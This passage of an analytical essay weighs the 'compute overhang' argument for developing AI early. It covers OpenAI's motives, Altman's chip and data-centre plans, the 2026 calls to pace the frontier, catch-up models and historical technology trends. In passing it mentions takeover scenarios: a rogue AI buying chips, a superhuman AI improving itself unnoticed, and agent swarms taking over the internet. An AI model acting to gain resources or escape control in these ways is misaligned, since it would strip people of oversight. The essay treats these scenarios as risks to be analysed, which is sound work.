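That November, Christiano went further and called for companies to stop improving their training algorithms. His proposal is close to what Conjecture recommended in 2023, but Conjecture objected to advancing capabilities without a theory of alignment, while Christiano was worried mainly about theft. Under his proposal, companies could therefore resume the work once their methods were secure.

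## The charge that the argument rationalizes what its makers wanted to do

Conjecture distrusted arguments for advancing AI partly because people can profit from believing them. Some of OpenAI's critics suspect that the company wanted to build powerful AI quickly anyway, and that the overhang argument let it present this as caution.

The argument could be right even if the critics are right about the motive, since people often have selfish reasons for saying true things. But a motive does affect how much anyone should learn from an endorsement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company would publish a safety argument for speed 95% of the time if speed were safer and 90% of the time if it weren't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that speed was safer should move only to about 51% on hearing the company make the argument. If a person with nothing to gain would make it 30%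 of the time when it was right and 10% when it was wrong, hearing it from that person should move the same listener from 50% to 75%.

So OpenAI's confidence in the overhang argument is very weak evidence that it is right, and readers have to check the steps themselves. But OpenAI didn't invent the argument to suit its plans. In 2010, five years before the company existed, Sandberg suggested removing software limits early. OpenAI may still have adopted the idea because it was convenient.

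### A promise to be careful later

In March 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander examined the charge in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He imagined the oil company ExxonMobil announcing that preventing climate change was its core value, and that it would do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might ask whether the threat would become real at any single point, and whether the company would keep selling oil as usual until then. The company might be lying, but even an honest one might keep waiting for a final proof that never came, because waiting was profitable.

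OpenAI's defenders could answer that warming does more harm with every degree, while AI may do little harm until it reaches a dangerous level. Alexander replied that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline". A year before he wrote, forecasters on Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043, which left alignment researchers about twenty years. By the time he wrote, the forecast was 2031, which left eight. He thought the forecasters had probably overreacted, but he blamed OpenAI for speeding things up.

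Alexander also pointed out that OpenAI's case for gradual release doesn't support going at full speed. A developer who wanted society to adjust step by step would release one system, then wait until people had fully adapted to it and researchers had learned all they could from it before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He wrote that nobody thought society had even partly adapted to any of these.

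Taken literally, his rule would stop development, because society never finishes adapting. If only one developer followed it, that developer would also soon fall behind. A weaker rule, which Altman's statement did not include, would be practical. Before each release, the developer could announce what it needed to learn before making the next one.

Alexander then tried to work out what OpenAI might really be thinking. He hadn't asked the company, so he relied on debates he had heard. Under what he called the compute argument, people could probably cope with an AI a little smarter than they are, such as one with an IQ of 200, but perhaps not with one at 1,000, so they would want as much time as possible between the two. An AI at 200 would be dangerous enough to be worth studying and might still be friendly enough to help with the research.

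If researchers find the easy improvements to algorithms now, the main limit when such an AI arrives will be computing power, which grows slowly and visibly. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers will need time to raise $1 billion for bigger ones, and people would probably notice if terrorists or a rogue AI ordered that many chips. If researchers don't find the easy improvements first, the AI at 200 could discover them itself and reach 1,000 before anyone noticed.

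This version is clearer than Altman's about why a shortage of chips is safer than a shortage of ideas. It also makes the argument depend heavily on chips staying scarce.

Alexander thought that losing time now could be worthwhile only if it really gained time later, if the later time was much more valuable, and if everyone then behaved as planned. He doubted all three conditions, the first two of which correspond to Christiano's *r* and *v*. As evidence against the first, he noted that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. This is a good objection to a different argument he considered, in which a careful company builds up a lead and uses it to work on safety near the end. It is a weaker objection to the compute argument, which doesn't require anyone to have a lead.

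The third condition depends on AI companies putting safety ahead of lucrative products when the stakes are highest. OpenAI soon gave people reason to doubt that it would. In 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the promise. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said after resigning that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and five people familiar with its work supported his account.

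Alexander also considered whether OpenAI was an ordinary company that published reassuring statements to defuse criticism. He tried to resist this conclusion because OpenAI had talked about safety since its founding in 2015. But he thought the company had never properly explained why it had started a race that people worried about AI had hoped to avoid. He decided to thank OpenAI for its promises and press it to make them firmer, and left himself a reminder to check by March 2024 whether this had produced any results.

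### Altman's plan for more chips

A company's spending is easier to check than its motives. By Altman's 2023 reasoning, a shortage of computing power helps keep takeoff slow. Someone who believed this might buy chips to stay competitive but wouldn't hurry to increase the world's supply.

In May 2023, three months after his statement on AGI, Altman told software developers at a private meeting in London that a shortage of specialised chips was holding back OpenAI's plans, according to *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (Kahn, 2023). By the following January, he was seeking billions of dollars for a network of chip factories because he expected the shortage to last, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024).

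In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about expanding the world's capacity to build chips. People familiar with the project said it might require $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to The Star's *OpenAI's Altman in talks to raise funds for chips, AI initiative* (2024). Daniel (2024) calculated in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* that $7 trillion was 13 times the value of all the chips sold worldwide in 2023.

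In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely quoted Altman's 2023 argument against him. Lovely predicted that Altman wouldn't raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of that sum would nearly double a year's spending on chipmaking equipment. More chips would bring AGI closer and enlarge the compute overhang that Altman had said he wanted to avoid. Lovely thought making computing cheaper was probably the purest way of advancing AI, because it speeds up progress without necessarily teaching anyone anything. He asked Altman to say whether he had changed his mind about overhangs.

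Another critic wrote that the plan invalidated the whole justification for OpenAI's strategy. That goes too far, because the case for releasing systems in small steps doesn't depend on chips. But the plan does conflict with the case for reaching AGI early, and with Christiano's version of the overhang argument, in which the clawback for hardware is negative.

Altman's public answers did not explain how the plan fits with his earlier worry about a compute overhang. He wrote on X that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centres than anyone was planning to build, and that building them was critical to economic competitiveness, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure* reported. He replied to critics of the project in general that people could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it would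 fail.

The factory network was only a proposal, but OpenAI then committed to data centres on an enormous scale. In August 2025 Altman told reporters to expect the company to spend "trillions of dollars" on them before long, according to Fortune (2025). *Thoughts on the AI buildout* examines his ambition to build a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. A year later, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The factory Altman wanted would take ten weeks to produce that much capacity.

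OpenAI explains this spending in commercial terms. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar describes a loop in which more capable models lead to better products, better products lead to more demand and use, and these help the company improve the whole system again. If she is right, success with software increases demand for hardware, which weakens the case for early discovery.

OpenAI's conduct therefore counts against the idea that fear of a compute overhang guided its decisions, at least from mid-2023. It doesn't show that Altman was insincere in February 2023, since he could have changed his mind or decided that competitiveness mattered more. It also doesn't refute the overhang argument. Lovely's criticism is strongest if Altman was right in February 2023, because then the chip plan makes takeoff more dangerous.

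### Do chips in use count?

The best defence of OpenAI is that an overhang consists of unused resources, and OpenAI was using its chips as soon as it got them, so it had no idle chips for a better algorithm to use. In August 2025 Altman said OpenAI had better models than it had released but lacked the capacity to offer them. By spring 2026, *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) was describing a shortage across the industry.

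In a forum discussion of Lovely's article, a commenter who worked on AI chips compared idle chips to stored explosives. If developers use each new batch immediately, the commenter argued, they see what the extra computing power does and can respond before the next batch arrives. Making chips much faster would then speed AI up without causing a sudden jump. The commenter imagined instead that investors ignored AI for twenty years while computing became 256 times cheaper. By then $27 billion would buy computing power that had once cost $7 trillion, and somebody would eventually use it to train a very large model.

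That is a fair description of a compute overhang, and using chips promptly helps prevent one. But takeoff can be dangerously fast even with no idle chips. In the two-date example, early discovery leaves about 1.9 years between human-level AI, at 100, and far stronger AI, at 800. Suppose instead that a huge building programme makes the stock of machines grow ninefold a year from year 1, rather than threefold, and that developers use every chip immediately. AI then reaches 100 about half a year earlier and climbs to 800 in only about 0.95 years, so the world has less time both before and after human-level AI.

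Another participant in the discussion made the point by imagining that the next century's progress in every field happened overnight. Very powerful AI would arrive the next day, which is about as fast as takeoff can get. So a developer who wants a slower takeoff has to speed up everything except some bottleneck that will hold AI back later. In his 2023 argument, Altman treated computing power as that bottleneck, and his chip plan was an attempt to widen it.

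Companies can reassign chips that are already in use. OpenAI moved much of its computing power from one group of models to others within a week in August 2026. If a company found a far better algorithm, it could take chips away from customers and use them to run or train the new AI. A hardware overhang in Sandberg's original sense depends on how many copies of a newly invented AI could run, and therefore on the total number of chips its owner can redirect.

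There could be a very large number of copies of a human-level AI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one site OpenAI will use could have computing power equivalent to about 5.1 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, by the end of 2028. The site could run about 5,100 copies if each needed the power of a thousand H100s, or almost 640,000 if each needed the power of eight.

The commenter who worked on chips partly answered this by saying that AI chips suit particular model designs, so an AI built on very different principles might not run well on them. The other participant replied that new factories would make whatever sold best, which could include more flexible chips, and that the extra supply would lower prices for other kinds of chips too. Specialisation also offers no protection if the first dangerous AI resembles the models that companies already run, which in 2026 seems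 at least as likely as a completely new design.

The defence therefore works against the accusation that OpenAI was stockpiling chips, but it doesn't reconcile the building programme with Altman's reasons for wanting AGI early. It could do that only if the chip supply would have grown about as fast without OpenAI. The same commenter's opponents couldn't rule that out, since other companies also wanted the chips. But if OpenAI's orders made little difference to the supply, its haste to reach AGI before more chips accumulated also needs a better explanation.

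### Money, prestige and the standard of proof

Conjecture made a broader version of the charge, which would apply even to people with no stake in OpenAI. It argued that advancing AI brings investment, published papers, prestige and excitement over new models, while alignment work brings much less. Clever people will therefore more readily find reasons to advance AI than reasons to hold back, whichever side is right. Conjecture compared this to justifying theft for one's own benefit. Stealing may sometimes be necessary, but someone who gains from it should have to produce unusually good evidence that it is.

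Shah called the claim about effort "pretty false" as a description of debates among safety researchers. In favour of advancing capabilities, he could find only a few paragraphs by Christiano, a short comment of his own and one other short post. The other side had long essays and a forum category about restraining AI. He later remembered two more arguments for advancing capabilities, that international politics might get worse and that AGI might help with other threats to humanity, but still thought more effort had gone into the case for caution. He agreed that in the wider world more effort had gone into the case for advancing capabilities.

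Shah also said that the incentives Conjecture described didn't match his experience at an academic safety centre or on DeepMind's alignment team. The commenter who had joined OpenAI did feel them, and reported that capabilities work was easier to fund and more prestigious. This person also felt a strong wish to believe that the danger was small. Shah advised finding out what motivates other people before telling them how to correct for it.

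Both can be right because they were describing different groups. A handful of safety researchers arguing on a forum had produced little propaganda for faster AI development, but a company looking for a reason to build AGI needed only one persuasive argument. Incentives can affect which arguments companies adopt and repeat, even when they don't affect who first thinks of them.

Christiano had an interest of his own in the related argument for sharing information about capabilities, because he had founded the organisation that housed ARC Evals, the testing group whose publications he was defending. He replied that he had believed in sharing such information before the project began. If so, the project can't have caused the belief, although working on it could have made the belief harder to give up. Altman's argument has a less reassuring history, because OpenAI had been building ever-larger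 language models for years before he published it.

A higher standard of proof is reasonable for a company that asks the public to accept extra danger based on its own argument. The company should state what would change its mind, and someone without a financial interest should check the numbers. But the same standard would be a poor way to settle a disagreement between two researchers when each has reason to distrust the other's incentives.

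### Slowing down can pay too

By September 2026 commentators were using the same kind of argument against people who wanted AI to slow down. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman agreed on X that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*).

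Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman saw a downside to putting more emphasis on safety but considered it worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. People usually find a statement more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, as a call to slow one's own business seems to.

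Thompson disputed this later that month. He believed concern about safety motivated the call, but argued that a slowdown would also solve several business problems for the leading AI companies. Their models were improving faster than customers could learn to use them, so a slowdown would give customers time to catch up. He had made a similar argument about Anthropic three months earlier, when he wrote that its sincere belief in safety conveniently justified goals that were good for business.

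Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested more bluntly that spending billions on a race to build the most capable models might not be the best sales pitch. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, recommended slowing down even to people who want AI to advance quickly, on the principle that "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". This nearly reverses Altman's 2023 argument that moving fast early would make later progress slow and smooth.

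If self-interest can explain both why OpenAI wanted to hurry in 2023 and why it wanted to slow down in 2026, it can't show which policy is safer. Money could still be a consistent motive, since a company could gain from speed while it is trying to get ahead and from slowing down once its models can do more than its customers use them for. But critics have interests and prior commitments too. Thompson already rejected the case for slowing down because he doubted anyone could foresee the future well enough to justify it.

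Conduct is again more informative. In November 2026, two months after Altman backed a slowdown, OpenAI arranged for another 457 megawatts of computing capacity over six years, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026). The deal is small compared with the 10-gigawatt campus, and the company may need the chips to serve customers. But a company that still feared a compute overhang would want a slowdown to cover chips as well as models.

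## Does held-back progress catch up in a jump?

A developer who fears an overhang expects AI to catch up quickly once a restraint ends or someone discovers a missing technique. If AI never catches up, a late discovery causes no bigger jump than an early one, and revealing techniques early only brings dangerous AI closer.

*Cruxes for overhang*, by Stein-Perlman for AI Impacts, describes two simple models of what happens after a delay. In the first, AI progress returns to its underlying curve once nothing holds developers back. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate from the point where it stopped. Suppose capability doubles every year and stalls at 8 for two years. In the first model, it jumps to 32 when the stall ends. In the second, it reaches 16 a year after the stall ends, and every later level also arrives two years late.

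These models correspond to different values of Christiano's clawback, *r*. The value is 0 if finding a technique two years late delays powerful AI by the full two years, and 1 if it causes no lasting delay.

Stein-Perlman thought developers would partly catch up but didn't know how much. He doubted they would catch up fully because they learn from each training run. A very large run would go better if they had done one a tenth of its size the year before. A field that has gone two years without a success would also have less money, talent and user data when it tried to catch up.

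### Which inputs keep growing

A training run's effective compute depends on how much computing power a dollar buys, how much the developer spends, and how efficient its algorithms are. A missing technique leads to a catch-up only if these inputs keep growing without it.

| Input | Recent growth per year | Does it grow while a technique is missing? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | Yes, if other customers pay for better chips |
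| Spending on a training run | 3.5-fold | Only if existing AI still attracts investors |
| Efficiency of algorithms and data | About 10-fold, very uncertain | Partly, through techniques that don't need the missing one |

The first two figures come from *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Multiplying them gives training compute growth of about fivefold a year, which matches what Epoch has measured since 2020. The third is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He gave an 80% range of 2 to 50 and said the guess might change from day to day. An earlier estimate he contributed to was threefold.

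On these figures, spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, measured in doublings. It is also the input most likely to stall, because investors have little reason to pay for ever-larger training runs if the results don't improve.

Chip progress depends less on AI when other customers want the same chips, but it comes in spurts. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely rose between early 2023 and mid-2024, then began roughly doubling each year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. A technique that appeared just after such a switch would run on better machines than one would expect from the average growth rate.

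Researchers would also keep improving other algorithms, and some of that work would produce some of the same gains as the missing technique. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested several improvements to language models separately and together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold. A late technique may therefore add less than tests of it alone would suggest.

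### A two-year delay in 2019 and in 2026

Suppose AI developers lack a technique for two years, during which chips keep improving but investors don't increase their spending. How quickly developers could return to the old curve after finding the technique depends heavily on when the delay happens.

In 2019, most graphics chips went to customers outside AI. Just before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, manufacturers were still making close to 100 million a year, mainly for video games, according to Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*. So a stall in AI then would hardly have affected chip progress. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, a 1.7-fold gain every two years. For 2026, the more recent rate of 1.49-fold a year gives a 2.2-fold gain in two years.

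The table uses fivefold yearly growth in training compute for both periods. The $2 million figure is invented, and the $15 billion is roughly what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing was worth in 2025.

| | Delay starting in 2019 | Delay starting in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal growth in training compute over two years | 25-fold | 25-fold |
| Growth from better chips alone | 1.7-fold | 2.2-fold |
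| Extra spending needed to return to the old curve | 14-fold | 11-fold |
| Value of a lab's computing before the delay | $2 million | $15 billion |
| Value needed afterwards | $29 million | $170 billion |
| Likely wait | Almost none | Two to five years |

Both cases need similar extra spending, but the waits are very different. By Epoch AI's estimates, a lab can rent up to about $30 million worth of computing almost immediately, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. At around $30 billion, chipmakers have to upgrade their factories, which takes about two years, and at around $300 billion they have to build new ones, which takes four or five. Each tenfold increase adds roughly a year to the wait.

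A field that stalled in 2019 could therefore have returned to the old curve within months, if investors were willing to pay. Training compute would have jumped 14-fold on top of whatever the new technique contributed, and *r* for hardware would have been close to 1. The overhang argument describes this situation.

Epoch AI expects investors to increase spending in steps of about tenfold and check the returns before going further, so even in 2019 the catch-up might have taken two steps. But investors can move quickly when AI impresses them. In 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year, according to Epoch. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year.

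### From spare chips to a shortage

Newman compares AI's rapid growth after 2022 to the spread of the World Wide Web in the 1990s. The Web spread quickly because homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines. AI developers similarly found an enormous chip industry, a huge stock of digital text, and office work that people already did on computers. Chip factories could switch from making other products to making AI chips.

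Newman writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, but he also says it doubles every seven months, which would mean growth of only about 170-fold by May 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also put the doubling time at seven months in January 2026, so 170-fold is the better estimate. That is still a very large increase, and it used up much of the slack.

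By May 2026, demand for computing was growing faster than supply. AI companies were tightening their usage limits, and the price of renting four-year-old H100 chips had stopped falling and was rising sharply. Newman cites a forecast that AI would take most of the world's production of ordinary computer memory in 2026. In November, Epoch AI found that developers still wanted more chips than they could get.

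The shortage affects some parts of a chip more than others. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic dies, the parts that do the calculations. Chipmakers could move a lot of logic production from phones and other products to AI, but they would have to build more memory and packaging capacity to use the extra dies.

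They probably wouldn't build that capacity if AI had stalled. Suppose spending on AI chips stands still for two years from 2026, while performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year. Annual sales of computing power then grow 2.2-fold over the two years instead of 6.25-fold, which leaves them a factor of 2.8 below the old trend. If sales go back to growing 2.5-fold a year, they reach each later level about 1.1 years late. About 0.9 years of the two-year delay are therefore recovered, so *r* is about 0.44.

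Even that may be too high, because weaker demand from AI would probably slow chip improvement too. In 2019, chips improved regardless of AI's progress, but in 2026 demand from AI funds much of the improvement. If the pace of improvement halved, *r* would fall to about 0.22.

New data centres also take time. A gigawatt site typically takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years. Construction can go faster when money is not a constraint, as when xAI built its first Colossus site, a smaller one, in 122 days. Packaging capacity can also grow quickly. It rose about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to figures Epoch AI collected, because chip designers urgently needed it.

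A single lab can still make a jump during a chip shortage by reassigning chips it already has. If its largest training run uses a tenth of them, the next one could be up to ten times as large. Epoch AI expected that labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two this way, even if their total compute grew more slowly.

The number of copies of an AI that existing chips can run is also growing faster than the number of chips. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. So a hardware overhang, in Sandberg's original sense, can grow even during a chip shortage.

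So a technique still undiscovered in 2026 could produce a jump later, using chips previously used for other work. But a lab can do this only once before it has to wait for new chips. The case for finding techniques early to prevent a sudden hardware catch-up was therefore stronger in 2019 than it is now.

### Techniques that gain more on bigger machines

The two-date example assumed that a technique gets ten times as much out of any machine. Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most important techniques help more as the amount of computing grows. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models, by training small versions of both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. They estimated that it would need about 77 times as much at the size of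 training runs in 2017.

A late discovery is more abrupt if the technique's gain grows with training size. Ho reads the same experiments as showing a 6.3-fold gain at one training size and a 26-fold gain at a size thirty times larger. If another technique followed that pattern, and training compute grew 25-fold during a two-year delay, its effect would be nearly four times as large after the delay as before it, so a tenfold jump would become almost fortyfold.

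The larger jump also favours the catch-up model. Developers who find such a technique late get the full benefit of the larger machine at once, so they end up where they would have been if they had found it early and used it on each machine in turn. But they catch up only if the machines kept growing in the meantime, which is less likely when the money for them comes from AI's own success.

An earlier study estimated that AI training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for about 3,360-fold, most of which came from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of both changes depend on size. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparent stream of new ideas was a few old ideas working better on bigger machines. Holding back one of the few important techniques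 could then produce a large jump, but holding back a minor one would make little difference.

The researchers' largest models had 29 million parameters, far fewer than modern ones, and their historical totals extrapolate from those experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger than any they performed. They also did not measure improvements in later stages of training, including those that teach models to reason.

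Ho thinks the bulk of software progress may come from better data. Some of that data takes a lot of labour and money to produce, and developers can't instantly make up two years of the work. A developer can save time by training on a stronger model's answers, which may be part of how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months. But if the entire field lacks a technique, nobody has a stronger model to learn from, so the speed at which rivals copy each other isn't evidence that a whole field can catch up quickly.

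Stein-Perlman suggested gauging how much a larger machine can achieve without newer software by asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of the same size in 2018. The answer depends on how fast software improved over the roughly four years before OpenAI trained the real one. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that algorithms improve only about 1.6-fold a year if data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, the 2018 version would have had about 1/7 of GPT-4's effective compute. It would have had about 1/80 if software improved threefold a year, and about 1/10,000 at Ho's tenfold rate.

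If the estimate of a seventh is right, developers who had stopped enlarging their training runs could recover most of the lost progress by buying chips, but they would recover very little that way if the estimate of a ten-thousandth is right. In that case, catching up would depend on whether researchers had kept improving their software during the delay.

### Can software advance without more chips?

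If AI systems can do research themselves, a shortage of chips might not slow a catch-up, because they could look for further software improvements on the machines they already had. But testing new algorithms also takes computing power.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this with a standard formula from economics. Let *K* be the computing power available for research, *L* the amount of research labour, and *Y* the speed of software progress. If both inputs have equal weight, then

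*Y* = [0.5*K*^p + 0.5*L*^p]^(1/p).

The number *p* describes how well labour can replace computing. If *p* is below zero, a fixed amount of computing limits how fast progress can go, no matter how many researchers there are. A study of American manufacturing implied a value of −0.4, which would limit progress to about 6 times its present speed. At −0.2 the limit is 32 times, and at 0 there is no limit.

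Forethought, a research group, doubted that figures from manufacturing apply to AI. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. Smarter researchers can also design better experiments and stop bad ones early, whereas the economic studies measured the effect of adding workers of the same kind. Over the previous decade, the largest training runs had grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing. Researchers could therefore run fewer experiments near that size, yet progress in algorithms hadn't slowed.

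Evidence from AI companies is mixed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs needed a fairly fixed mix of computing and researchers, they should have spent a growing share of their budgets on staff. They didn't, which suggests that computing and labour can replace each other.

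The result reverses if the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the leading models. Those experiments became more expensive, and labs spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which is consistent with researchers being unable to do without large experiments. So the answer depends on whether small experiments are good enough, and we can't tell that from the budget data.

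In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) calculated that a compute bottleneck would cut the estimated returns to software research about threefold, to below 1. Above 1, each round of AI-driven research makes the next one faster. Ho and Whitfill proposed testing this directly, for instance by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring each team's progress.

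Another limit would apply even with plenty of chips. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises Phil Trammell's July 2026 argument that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might hold back millions of automated researchers.

The two sides' estimates are closer than their conclusions suggest. Forethought gave a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year. Ho, who expects chips to be a strong bottleneck, put the chance of a similar event at about 15%.

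Making up for a two-year delay takes much less than that. To return to the old curve within a year, researchers would have to make three years' progress in one. Even the strict manufacturing limit allows a threefold speed-up, although with a fixed number of chips it would take about 22 times as much research labour. OpenAI's count of agent work in August 2026 implied about four times as much labour as its staff alone provided, if a day of an agent's work is worth a day of a person's.

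A chip shortage makes a fast catch-up less likely but doesn't rule it out, so it doesn't guarantee the slow takeoff that Altman hoped for.

### What happened in other technologies

In a 2023 study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for catch-up growth in the history of other technologies. He searched a database of 135 performance curves, most of which track a technology's cost and output over time, and 21 case studies of technological progress. A good example would have a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the trend because some important input had kept improving. He found none among several hundred graphs.

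The closest case to a catch-up jump was the land speed record. It barely rose between 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car first set the record in 1963. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, but stalled again just short of its old trend. Few people were trying to break the record, so people working on a more valuable technology might have used the new engines sooner.

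Heninger also considered Prohibition. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient. He couldn't find good figures for production costs, but Americans drank less just after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper. The evidence is weak, since drinking habits could have changed for many other reasons.

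Nuclear power is an example of what experts expect when a barrier to progress is eased. Its costs were falling steadily in the 1960s, before stricter regulation reversed the trend. Supporters say lighter regulation could make new plants about ten times cheaper, which would return costs to their 1960s level. Nobody predicts that plants would become about a million times cheaper, as they would if costs caught up with the old trend extended to the present, although that trend would probably have ended long ago anyway.

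Readers suggested the treaties that limited navies between the world wars as an example. The United States had seven large aircraft carriers when it entered World War II and built 27 more by 1945. The aircraft they carried had kept improving while the treaties restricted ships. Heninger found possible catch-up growth in the total weight of the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not in those of other great powers. The data were also unreliable, in places off by a factor of about ten. Countries build warships mainly because they expect or are fighting a war, so the American expansion may have had little to do with the earlier limits.

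Heninger concluded that after a temporary ban, AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and skilled workers leave a banned field, and suppliers improve an input more slowly when they lose a major customer. His study is a good reason not to assume a full catch-up, but it isn't strong evidence against one. Sudden pauses with an outside cause are rare, so most of the graphs couldn't have shown an overhang even if one follows every such pause.

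Heninger's study also covers bans, while the case for early publication is about missing ideas. Once researchers find a missing idea, they can use it in full immediately, without waiting for a law to be repealed. The most relevant cases here are two that he set aside because the pauses had technical causes.

The first case is optical fibre. The distance and speed at which fibres could carry data rose steadily, paused, and then grew rapidly until they were back on the earlier trend, which continued for more than a decade. Engineers had moved between most earlier generations of fibre by making one major change, but the move from the third to the fourth needed three at once. It took longer and brought a larger improvement.

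Particle accelerators followed a similar pattern. Each design gave smaller and smaller improvements until physicists invented a new one, and progress sped up again. The record collision energy rose in three such waves between about 1930 and 2010.

These cases show that a field short of ideas can catch up quickly once it gets them, which supports the overhang argument better than anything in the history of bans. But Heninger picked them out of hundreds of graphs because they showed a pause followed by faster growth, so they don't show how often such catch-up happens. Many of the other graphs had pauses followed by similar or slower growth, and sudden jumps more often followed a period of accelerating growth than a pause.

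The cases also don't show that early publication would have helped. If optical fibre needed three changes at once, revealing one early would have produced no improvement, and might only have helped engineers get all three sooner. The overhang argument also holds only if the late jump was bigger than an early one would have been. It isn't clear that the jump grew because some other resource had been accumulating, since a new design can be much better than the old one whenever it arrives.

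### What would decide between the models

The clearest test would involve a technique that the whole field lacked, so nobody could copy it from a leader. Researchers would need to measure how fast AI was improving before and after the technique arrived. If the field catches up, capability rises unusually fast until it meets the old curve, and then growth slows again. If progress only resumes, the fast phase never comes, or it ends with AI still below the old curve.

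Reasoning models may provide a partial test. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced them in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If growth falls back towards 6 points while computing power keeps increasing at the same rate, the technique was probably using up a stock of easy gains that would still have been there for a later discovery. If growth stays at 14 points, finding the technique two years later would have left AI 16 points behind, and later progress would not have made up the difference.

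## Would the insights have surfaced anyway, and did revealing them smooth progress?

Revealing a technique early matters only if other developers would otherwise have gone without it for some time. If a rival was a month away from finding it, disclosure speeds the rival up by only a month and does little to prevent a jump, because training compute that grows fivefold a year grows by only about 14% in a month. If nobody else would have found the technique for two years, disclosure could bring progress forward considerably and also prevent a large jump.

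### What each side should expect to see

Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising by 10 points a year, then rises by 15 points a year for the two years after a disclosure. The table shows what could happen over the next four years.

| | Yearly growth, years 1–2 | Yearly growth, years 3–6 | Total gain after year 6 | Lead over the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 10 | 10 | 60 | None |
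| Disclosure fully smooths progress | 15 | 7.5 | 60 | None |
| Growth returns to its old rate | 15 | 10 | 70 | 1 year |
| Growth stays faster | 15 | 15 | 90 | 3 years |

If disclosure smooths progress, growth later has to fall below its old rate, because developers have already made the easy improvements. That slowdown would be evidence of what Christiano calls the clawback. If disclosure only accelerates AI, growth stays higher and the lead keeps getting longer.

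Growth that merely returns to 10 points a year is harder to interpret. The old trend is used to estimate what would have happened without the disclosure, but somebody might have found the technique in year 5 anyway and gained the missing 10 points at once. The disclosure would then have caused no lasting acceleration. Settling the question from a growth curve therefore also requires an estimate of how long rediscovery would have taken.

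### Scaling laws and GPT-3

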